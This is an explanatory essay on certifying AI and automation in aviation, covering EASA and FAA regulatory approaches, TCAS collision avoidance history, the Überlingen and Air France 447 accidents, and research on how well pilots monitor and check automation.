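EASA now uses a simpler test, based on reliance, for software tools used by approved aviation organisations. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without verifying it, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. The same test would be useful in the cockpit because it depends on whether anyone actually checks the system's advice, regardless of the system's nominal role.

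### From guidance to European rules

EASA is turning part of the concept papers into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reported a three-month consultation and warnings that compliance could require significant investment.

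Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal, also still to come, will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. Until then, the general specifications leave open much of what an aircraft manufacturer, as opposed to an aerodrome or an air traffic control provider, would have to do.

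Level 3 is at an earlier stage. On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. The new issue covers operations in which the human is remote or absent, and extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly represented knowledge (EASA, 2026).

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters, describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" takes over the role of the watchful human. EASA intends both to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight.

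Delegated oversight avoids the problem of a bored or distracted supervisor, but engineers must then prove that the overseer works. They can use ordinary methods to verify a simple device that checks whether a commanded turn stays within a permitted bank angle. Checking whether another aircraft is present is much harder. It requires another way of perceiving traffic, such as radar, because an overseer that also depends on a learned camera system may miss the same aircraft in haze.

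Proposed Issue 3 could also alter the order of introduction. Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails, and given no credit for accidents it prevents. As mefby explains, EASA proposes that a system with a demonstrated "net safety benefit" could have its required assurance level reduced by one. A dedicated EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and no system could go below a set minimum level.

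A good argument for this is that a detector that finds most of the aircraft pilots overlook might prevent many collisions, but it prevents none while its developer struggles to meet a standard written for equipment that only adds risk. However, the people who benefit may not be the ones who are harmed, because a turn prompted by a false detection can endanger an aircraft that was never on a collision course. The size of the benefit also depends on whether pilots keep looking out for other aircraft, which the manufacturer would have to predict before the detector entered service. EASA would accept some evidence from shadow operation, where a system runs in real service but its outputs have no effect.

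According to mefby, Proposed Issue 3 also opens the guidance to off-the-shelf models, including large language models, under strict limits on criticality.

### The FAA's route

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA relies on what it calls the safety continuum, the range of risk that society will accept in different kinds of flying, rather than a series of levels like EASA's. Safety expectations are highest for scheduled passenger services and lower for research flights and drones, so the FAA proposes to begin with drones, experimental aircraft and minor functions.

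An applicant can follow this route without ever offering an advisory system. The FAA keeps early requirements modest because, if every project had to meet the standard of proof for an airliner, the cost would keep companies from gaining the experience the FAA needs to decide what that standard should be.

The FAA expects this experience to inform its methods of assurance, but it doesn't claim that success on drones qualifies a product for airliners. That restraint is sensible, because a detector that works at 100 metres over farmland has been exposed to very little of what an airliner's camera would capture above cloud or on the approach to a busy airport. Knowledge about which tests predicted the detector's failures may carry over, and that would help with any later product.

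The FAA can write issue papers for each project, suited to its design. It expects its existing performance-based regulations for systems and equipment to be adequate for a model that designers train in advance and then freeze, but it considers the detailed guidance for software and complex hardware inadequate. The FAA treats systems that keep learning in flight as a research topic. They might need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or repeated certification, because they have no fixed version to approve.

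### Tool or teammate

The regulators disagree most clearly about how to describe the automation. One of the FAA's principles is "Avoid Personification". In its view, AI can perform autopilot functions and affect how the crew works, but it cannot be a copilot or part of crew-resource management, the discipline of using everyone and everything available to a crew. The FAA also deliberately leaves the subject of trust in AI out of the roadmap.

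Two safety arguments support this principle. First, describing software as a crew member obscures the fact that its designer and developer are responsible for its behaviour. Second, it encourages pilots to expect human failures. A captain can usually tell when a tired first officer becomes slow or forgetful, but a neural network may handle a thousand scenes perfectly and then misread, with high confidence, one that looks easy to a person. The FAA wants pilots to understand that the system is not someone "with whom they can reason or negotiate".

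EASA, by contrast, gives a "virtual co-pilot" as its example of Level 2B, and expects pilots at that level to need explanations so that they can negotiate with the system towards common goals. Some of the difference is vocabulary, since EASA uses the term "situation awareness" for ease of reading while acknowledging that such systems have only a "situation representation". It also keeps the human accountable for operations at Levels 1 and 2, so it does not treat the software as a responsible colleague.

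EASA and the FAA still disagree somewhat after accounting for their different vocabulary. EASA's objectives for Level 2 include systems that can process arguments from the pilot and defend their own proposals. A designer could build those functions and still train pilots to regard the system as a machine with unfamiliar faults. But fluent conversation would probably make that training harder to remember under pressure, and the FAA's warning applies most strongly to this kind of interface.

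The regulators also differ in scope. EASA includes an ethics-based assessment of matters such as loss of skill and data protection, whereas the FAA leaves the ethical use of AI out of its roadmap and deals with bias only where it affects safety. EASA tells manufacturers in more detail what to prepare, but risks setting objectives before anyone knows how to meet them. The FAA leaves more room for unexpected designs, but companies know less at the start about what evidence will satisfy the agency.

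The two regulators may converge through a joint technical standard for developing and approving aviation products that contain machine learning. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, and its working group combines WG-114 of EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, with SAE International's G-34. EASA listed the standard as work in progress in March 2024, and Waller still listed the group among the agency's collaborators in November 2025. The FAA intends to help develop such standards and use them where they suit aviation. A common standard could let manufacturers follow one development process in Europe and the United States, even if the regulators continued to classify the pilot's role differently.

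### A traffic detector on the route

PilotEye is a real product much like the traffic detector. The Swiss company Daedalean developed it with the avionics manufacturer Avidyne to find other aircraft in camera images and show them to the pilot, which puts it at the advisory end of EASA's scale. The developers applied for approval in December 2021 at assurance level C, the highest that EASA initially accepts for a learned component. They expected certification to take about four years, until the end of 2025, even though the pilot makes every decision.

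In its September 2026 paper, EASA says that developers are already exploring AI assistance for aircrew, but it names no approved product. Cockpit developers were still presenting advisory systems at EASA's conference in Cologne that month. AVweb reported that one of ten finalists in a competition there was FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, stressed that the pilot "remains the decision-maker".

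## Collision avoidance in aircraft, from advice to automatic manoeuvre

Since 1990, airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, which detects other aircraft and recommends a manoeuvre to avoid them. It finds traffic by radio, unlike PilotEye, which uses a camera. TCAS II works independently of air traffic control and is a last resort for when controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It entered service as an advisory system, but pilots now have to follow its advice almost without exception, and on some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can carry it out.

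### From a radio reply to a recommended climb

When another aircraft is near, TCAS II goes through these steps about once a second:

1. It sends out radio interrogations, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. The delay gives the distance, the antenna gives a rough bearing, and the reply usually includes the other aircraft's altitude.
2. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach. Two aircraft four nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots have about 30 seconds.
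3. If the time and the projected miss distance are both small enough, it issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre.
4. If the threat grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a recommended vertical manoeuvre such as a descent at 1,500 feet per minute.
5. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units exchange messages so that their advisories take the aircraft in opposite vertical directions.

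*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS chooses a manoeuvre. The software projects a standard climb and a standard descent, and chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then looks for the gentlest advisory in that direction that still gives enough separation, 400 feet in the example given. If the other aircraft does something unexpected, TCAS can strengthen the advisory or reverse it.

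Each TCAS projection assumes that the pilot responds after five seconds and then accelerates the aircraft vertically at 0.25 g. If the pilot waits ten seconds, the aircraft may not achieve the projected separation, even if every measurement was right.

### Why the first version only advised

Early collision avoidance technology made advice easier to accept than automatic control. The FAA's *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* recounts that manufacturers built several collision avoidance systems in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The systems worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that in busy airspace they would produce so many unnecessary alarms that crews would stop believing them. If the systems had also flown the aircraft, each of those alarms would have caused a needless manoeuvre.

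TCAS II reduced this problem but did not remove it. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports. The FAA's safety studies predicted that TCAS would cause some near-collisions but reduce the overall number to less than a tenth of the total without it. A manufacturer seeking approval for automatic manoeuvres would have had to defend the near-collisions the system caused without arguing that a pilot might reject a bad recommendation.

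In 1981 the FAA decided to develop TCAS, which it tested on airliners in stages. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype in shadow operation for about 900 hours of scheduled service, with the displays hidden from the pilots while observers and recorders logged the advice it would have given. In 1987 Piedmont flew an improved version for about 1,200 hours with displays that the pilots could see and act on. United and Northwest then added about 4,500 hours with near-production equipment.

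These trials totalled some 6,600 hours, enough to show how often alerts occurred, whether they seemed sensible and how to train crews, but too few to show how many collisions TCAS would prevent. By Katz and colleagues' figures, airliners had roughly one mid-air collision per seven million flight hours in 1970, so there would almost certainly have been none during the trials. Estimates of the safety benefit had to come from simulation, and depended on what the simulated pilots did.

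### How the advice became close to an order

A 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, led Congress to require TCAS II, and airlines had until the end of 1993 to fit it to passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats in US airspace. Pilots could still decline an advisory, but under FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

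A harder problem arose when a controller gave the opposite instruction. International procedures did not make clear which instruction to follow, and pilots from different countries had learned different habits.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev carried 69 people, many of them children, and the freighter carried two pilots. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations, with some of his equipment down for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

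Seconds later the two TCAS units issued coordinated advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the DHL freighter to descend. The freighter's pilots followed theirs. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend. One of them pointed out that TCAS called for a climb, but the controller, who did not know about either advisory, repeated his instruction to descend, and they kept going down. The aircraft collided a little over half a minute after the advisories began, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

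The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other did not. They would very probably have missed each other if both crews had followed it, and probably also if both had ignored it, because the freighter would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. This weakens the case for the pilot as an independent check, at least when the advice coordinates two aircraft, since a pilot who overrides an advisory also undermines the one given to the other crew.

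The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) responded by clarifying in its procedures that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the conflict is over. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) repeats the duty to comply immediately. The pilot still flies the manoeuvre that TCAS advises, but has little choice about whether to follow it.

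Engineers also changed the software. In both the Überlingen collision and a 2001 near-collision over Japan, a crew manoeuvred against the TCAS advisory, and both aircraft moved in the same vertical direction. In 2004, European specialists proposed that TCAS reverse its advice more readily in this situation. Engineers from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the FAA evaluated the change (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018). It became part of version 7.1, whose standard appeared in 2008.

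### How often pilots follow the advice

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) measured pilot compliance in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation. They examined 1,176 initial resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using 12 months of radar data that covered more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace.

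The result depends heavily on how one defines compliance. Under the stricter method, which follows existing industry guidance, a pilot complies if the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. Only 38% did, and 34% counted as moving in the opposite direction. This method can count pilots as non-compliant even when they respond exactly as the designers assumed. For example, an aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS issues a level-off advisory will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds after such a response.

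Michalski and Drozdowski therefore devised a second method that allows five seconds for reaction, the standard acceleration and some error in the radar data. Opposite responses fell to 1%, but correct ones rose only to 55%.

| Initial advisory | Number assessed | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
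| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Stop descending | 282 | 69% | 23% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Stop climbing | 342 | 62% | 32% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| All | 894 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

Pilots did worst when the advisory required a new climb or descent. In the 38 cases where the aircraft was in level flight when such an advisory came, only two pilots followed it correctly, and 24 did not respond at all. The sample is small, and radar that updates every four seconds cannot time a response precisely. Still, compliance is easiest to see in these cases, and it fell far short of the pilot response assumed in the design of TCAS.

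Non-compliance also seems to reduce safety. In the close encounters with a single descend advisory, aircraft that followed it passed with an average vertical separation of 393 feet, compared with 250 feet when the pilots did nothing. These averages come from only five and nine cases respectively, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

Pilots report following more advisories than radar data indicate. In EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA not followed*, a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, respondents reported not following 15% of advisories. The main reason, given in 45% of those cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. That may sometimes be a sound reason, though pilots can easily watch the wrong aircraft. It can't explain all the non-compliance, because Michalski and Drozdowski found that compliance with climb advisories was also poor above 29,000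 feet, where pilots are less likely to see traffic in time.

Earlier American evidence supports the same conclusion. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites a study in which 64% of pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and 23% moved in the wrong one. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the designers' model of the pilot and how real pilots behave. Boeing made a similar mistake with MCAS, although there the pilot had to stop what the automation was doing, whereas a pilot using TCAS has to carry out the manoeuvre it selects.

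### Letting the autopilot respond

A manufacturer can deal with that mismatch by replacing the pilot's response with one that fits the model. Airbus does this with AP/FD TCAS, named after the autopilot and the flight director, which displays the manoeuvre the pilot should fly. If the autopilot is on when a resolution advisory arrives, it flies the climb or descent; otherwise the pilot flies it by hand, guided by the flight director. The pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any point, so the automatic manoeuvre is supervised automation.

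According to *risks from in flight pilot error persist*, a press report republished by 50SKYSHADES, Airbus equipped the A380 and A350 this way partly because it feared pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. ICAO has passed on a recommendation that Airbus operators use the mode as much as possible.

Coupling the autopilot to TCAS adds little to the hazard from a bad advisory, because a pilot who obeys the rules would also fly a needless descent if TCAS recommended it. A safety case could therefore claim little credit for the pilot's judgement even before the coupling. But the coupling adds new failures, which the manufacturer has to cover in its safety assessment. The autopilot might descend when TCAS called for a climb, manoeuvre without any advisory, or disconnect partway through a manoeuvre. If it disconnects, it also has to alert the crew clearly, because a pilot who thinks it is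 still flying will lose seconds needed to avoid the other aircraft.

Automatic response may not ensure compliance with resolution advisories if pilots can disconnect it. In the simulator tests reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots fully complied in 68% of runs. An automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance during crossing climbs, in which the aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. A plausible reason is that pilots intervened because climbing towards the traffic looked wrong. Training also helped, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

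An autopilot also follows unnecessary advisories that a pilot might have declined, so reducing their number becomes more important. About 65% of the initial advisories in the EUROCONTROL data were instructions to level off, typically issued because an aircraft was approaching its assigned altitude fast with another aircraft at the next level. Airbus offers a second function, TCAS Alert Prevention, which makes the autopilot level off more gently when a traffic advisory sounds, so that the aircraft can follow the controller's original plan without triggering a resolution advisory.

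### ACAS X

Unnecessary alerts were also a reason to replace the logic of TCAS. TCAS II uses a large set of if-then rules, and Katz and colleagues explain that changing one rule can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. In the 2000s, researchers proposed an alternative that became the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X. Its designers specify what they want to avoid and use a computer to calculate when to alert.

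They begin with a probabilistic model of how two aircraft may move over the next second, given their altitudes, vertical speeds, time to closest approach and any advisory already in force. They assign a very large cost to a collision and smaller costs to alerts and changes of advice. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards, calculating the expected cost of each possible advisory in each situation:

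Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the present situation and a is the advisory, which can be to stay silent. C is the immediate cost, P is the probability of reaching each next situation s′, and the last term is the cost of the best choice from there. This method, called dynamic programming, produces a table of costs before the aircraft flies. In flight, the system represents its uncertainty about the other aircraft as a set of weighted possibilities, averages the costs across them, and picks the advisory with the lowest average.

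As an invented example, suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 1. If the risk of collision is 2 in 10,000 without an alert and 0.5 in 10,000 with one, the expected penalty is 2 for silence and 1.5 for alerting (1 for the alert and 0.5 for the remaining risk), so the system alerts. If the risk without an alert is only 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty for silence falls to 1 and the system waits. Designers set the balance between safety and unnecessary alerts by choosing the penalties, but they must also show that the model resembles real traffic.

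The FAA counts ACAS X as a use of machine learning. The system differs from a neural network trained on images because engineers specify its model and costs, and its lookup table stays fixed in service.

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, issues the same vertical advisories as TCAS II, so crews have little to relearn. Other versions serve smaller or less manoeuvrable aircraft. ACAS Xu, for larger uncrewed aircraft, adds turns because these aircraft may climb too slowly to rely on vertical manoeuvres. It can also use radar or camera tracks of aircraft that have no transponder. A remote pilot may receive the advisory late, or not at all if the radio link fails, so the aircraft can carry out the manoeuvre automatically.

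RTCA published standards for ACAS Xa in 2018 and ACAS Xu in 2020. In an October 2025 review, Katz and colleagues describe ACAS X as an accepted international standard but still name TCAS as the system airliners must carry. Acceptance lets manufacturers build to the standard, but it doesn't show that many aircraft use ACAS X.

### What the advisory years contributed

The development of TCAS supports staging in one respect: evidence about whether the system detected traffic and chose sensible manoeuvres remained useful after the response became automatic. Airbus could couple its autopilot to advisories that airlines had been receiving for nearly two decades, and the designers of ACAS X could use recorded encounters to build and test their models.

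Evidence about overall safety from the advisory years was less applicable to automatic manoeuvres, because outcomes in those years depended on both the software and the pilots. Some pilots declined unnecessary advisories and some failed to follow necessary ones, and an autopilot changes how often each happens.

Much of the case for automatic response to TCAS advisories came from records of human error during the advisory period. Supporters of staging don't usually anticipate this, because they expect that period to build trust in the automation while the human catches its errors.

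Several problems arose only because pilots had to carry out the advice themselves. Some responded late or weakly, and some misunderstood the wording. Learmount, in *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, reports that the pilot of a climbing Airbus A319 heard "adjust vertical speed" and climbed faster, although the advisory always meant a reduction. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off", but an autopilot connected directly to the advisory would not have needed either phrase.

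Automatic response does not remedy every human error, however, because the autopilot has no advisory to follow if the crew has left TCAS in a mode that doesn't issue them. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 that flew with resolution advisories switched off for at least five minutes at altitude. They believed that most of these crews had selected the wrong mode.

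The steps took a long time, even with a fairly simple function and strong public pressure after each collision.

| Step | Period | Approximate duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FAA decision to regular airline service | 1981–1990 | 9 years |
| Regular service to the US fitting deadline | 1990–1993 | 3 years |
| Regular advisory service to Airbus's automatic response | 1990–2009 | 19 years |
| Überlingen to the European deadline for version 7.1 on all required aircraft | 2002–2015 | 13 years |

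The European deadline comes from a 2024 FAA presentation. For most of those 13 years, airliners kept flying with reversal logic that specialists already knew was weak when one crew disobeyed.

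## How well people check the automation they supervise

Airline pilots often respond too slowly or too weakly to good advice from TCAS. The case for starting with advice depends instead on pilots rejecting bad advice and stopping automation that is doing the wrong thing. With the traffic detector, the pilot's job is to reject a bad turn in role (b) and to stop one in role (c). People are unreliable at both, but mostly for different reasons.

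### Judging advice before acting on it

Automation bias leads to omission errors, when a person misses something the automation didn't report, and commission errors, when she follows wrong advice despite evidence against it.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested whether 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator would miss automation failures and act on a false warning. The automation sometimes failed without warning, for example by loading the wrong altitude, but the displays showed enough information for the pilots to notice. On average they missed about 55% of these failures. The automation also gave a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine indications stayed normal. Every pilot who received the warning eventually shut the engine down, although pilots had said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not justify doing so. About two-thirds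 later remembered at least one supporting sign of fire that the simulator had never shown.

That study had no comparison group flying without the automation. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) included a group without automation, but tested students on a simpler monitoring task. Some students had an aid that was usually right, and all of them knew the gauges were always right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time.

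A student at a desk has much less at stake than a pilot, but the pilot has a similar incentive to skip checks. If the detector is right 99 times in 100, skipping the check saves her effort every time and does no harm in those 99 cases.

A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but telling pilots they would be held accountable had no significant effect.

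Showing the system's uncertainty looks more promising. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave pilots in a simulator an aid that diagnosed icing on the wings or tail. Pilots who could see the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. A traffic detector could display its confidence in the same way, which would help with an uncertain detection in haze, but not with an error to which a neural network assigns high confidence.

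*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference across the experiments, which is a reason for caution about the icing result.

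In these experiments, where people alone outperformed the AI alone, combining the two usually produced a gain, presumably because people could tell when to ignore the AI. Where the AI was better, people tended to overrule it at the wrong moments. This complicates staged certification, because a pilot's veto is most useful while the detector is poor and may reduce accuracy by the time the detector has a good record. But a veto that lowers average accuracy can still improve safety, since a pilot who rejects several harmless recommendations may also reject one that would have been fatal.

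Most of those experiments used AI that predates current language models. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a 2025 survey of 319 people who use generative AI at work, Lee and colleagues found that people reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI for a task, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability. The survey relied on self-reports and did not measure whether people caught errors, but the pattern is what we would expect from automation bias.

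### Watching a system that already acts

Once the detector turns the aeroplane by itself, the pilot no longer has a moment when she must decide. Instead, she has to keep looking for a fault that will probably not occur on this flight, or this year.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the standard laboratory test of how well people check automation. Participants did three computer tasks loosely based on flying. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while automation dealt with faults on the engine gauges. If the automation missed a fault, the participant was supposed to notice and correct it. For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of the faults, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, the share alternated between those two figures every ten minutes.

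Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose automation varied in reliability detected roughly 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, participants detected the automation's failures very efficiently, and varying its reliability made no difference.

The participants could see the faults, but they stopped looking for them when they had other work to do. This was a fairly sensible use of their attention, and a busy pilot would be tempted to do the same. An airline could give the pilot nothing else to do, but she would get bored over a long flight, and automation that needs someone's full attention saves very little work. Making the detector erratic would keep her alert, but no certifier would approve a detector that was unreliable by design.

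The automation's failures in this experiment showed on a gauge. Tan et al. describe a harder problem, "silent reliability degradation", in which a system gets worse without any indication, and the operator has to infer the decline from scattered errors while doing her own work. A camera-based detector could degrade this way when flying from clear air into haze.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less uniform. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, a meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi (2025), reports mixed results from earlier studies. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more when partial automation was on. Some found that mental workload was too low or too high, while others found that it was about the same as in ordinary driving.

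Some users of AI agents choose to move from judging advice to supervising action. Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before each action or carry on without asking. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They were still paying some attention, and perhaps had learned where to direct it. But an interruption shows only that a user stepped in, and the figures don't include errors that nobody noticed. Also, unlike a pilot after a bad turn, a programmer can usually undo a bad edit an hour later.

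### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that these problems come from the division of work itself between operator and machine. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from the flight deck. In her account, a designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left to do whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, watch the rest, and take over when it fails.

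Taking over from automation requires skills that operators lose through disuse. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and corrects. After enough time spent only monitoring, the experienced operator controls the process like a novice and has trouble telling whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from her own clumsy handling. She is also most likely to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

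An operator supervising automation needs two kinds of knowledge. One is a general understanding of how the process behaves, which she develops by using it and seeing the results, and which fades without use. The other is a picture of what the process is doing now, which takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over from automation in seconds has to act without that picture.

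Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Her deepest objection is that the operator may be unable to judge the automation. If the engineers chose a computer because it weighs more information, faster and more accurately than a person can, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them, only whether the results seem acceptable. If the traffic detector triggered a false turn, the operator would have to decide whether the turn looked reasonable without knowing what the detector had picked up.

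This objection is weaker where checking the computer's work is easier than doing it. A pilot can't calculate an efficient descent as quickly as a computer, but she can easily see that the aircraft is about to go below a safe altitude. The objection applies fully when the only way she can check the computer's work is to repeat it.

Bainbridge did not conclude that engineers should give up on automation. Her remedies included:

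- alarms for rare events, and where necessary alarms on the alarms;
- automatic systems that fail obviously, and that also watch for unusual trends, because a controller which keeps correcting for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late;
- a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice if that is impractical;
- training in general strategies for solving problems, since nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of;
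- reliable automatic responses to failures that develop within seconds.

If engineers can't provide that last safeguard and the cost of failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

She also doubted that advice would preserve people's skills. Someone following instructions reacts more slowly than someone who works out the sequence herself, and gets no practice at working it out. This is a problem for staged certification, because an operator who has spent years accepting recommendations may be badly prepared to supervise the system when it starts to act.

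Later evidence supports part of what she said about skill. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and handling of the controls were mostly intact, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising an instrument failure. Flying by hand for a few minutes on a clear day would do little to maintain those skills. The FAA encourages pilots to maintain manual flying skills and asks designers to consider the loss of physical and mental skills. It acknowledges that no method exists for deciding which skills pilots no longer need.

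### Air France 447

A crew can also lose control after automation disconnects with a clear warning. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected with a warning, and the flight controls changed to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

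The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The aircraft was still flying normally, and keeping its pitch and thrust roughly steady would have kept it safe while they sorted out the speed readings. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall, even after the captain returned. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

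The crew of Air France Flight 447 knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, so better monitoring would not have helped much. They had to understand why it had disconnected and fly by hand at an altitude where pilots rarely do so, whereas pilots dealing with MCAS had to stop automation that kept acting. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that the co-pilots had not trained for manual handling at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The stall warning also misled them, because it stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected it as invalid, and came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

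The BEA also reviewed earlier flights on which A330 and A340 crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control. Pilots can therefore manage this failure, and usually did, but a high success rate would offer little reassurance if the exceptions end in crashes like that of flight 447.

EASA had identified several of the same weaknesses before the BEA published its final report. Werfelman (2012) reported in *Smoothing Automation's Path* that the agency examined more than 100 problems between crews and automation and gave 12 top priority. These included the decline of manual and mental flying skills, difficulty regaining control when automation disconnects at its limits, and alarms that signal a condition such as a stall without telling the pilot to push the nose down. EASA nonetheless considered European aviation "well defended" against such problems if everyone followed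 the regulations and best practices. Better alerts are probably the easiest available remedy, since an instruction to push the nose down requires less diagnosis from a startled pilot than the word "stall". However, if the instruction is wrong, the pilot may follow it anyway, which is a commission error.

### More automation, harder falls

Experiments that compare different amounts of automation can test Bainbridge's argument more directly than accidents can. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. DOA stands for degree of automation, which rises when a system takes over later functions, such as deciding instead of analysing, or does more of any one function. The lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is their term for the idea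 that more automation improves results while it works and makes them worse when it fails.

Because many of the experiments didn't report the size of their effects, the researchers ranked the conditions in each one and correlated the rankings. A correlation of +1 means performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means it always got worse. The average correlation with routine performance was +0.51 across 16 experiments. Across the nine that measured how people coped after the automation broke down, it was −0.34. These correlations measure how consistently performance improved or worsened, not how much it changed.

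The effect looked strongest when automation moved from analysing a situation to choosing an action. In experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, though the second figure is based on only two experiments.

NASA lecture slides illustrate the boundary between showing information and recommending an action with a collision avoidance aid, which can display threatening traffic or tell the pilot to climb. The same boundary separates the detector's traffic display from its recommended turn, although both are advisory. If the boundary is real, a manufacturer could weaken the pilot's ability to cope even at the advisory stage, before the detector has any authority, by adding a recommendation to the display.

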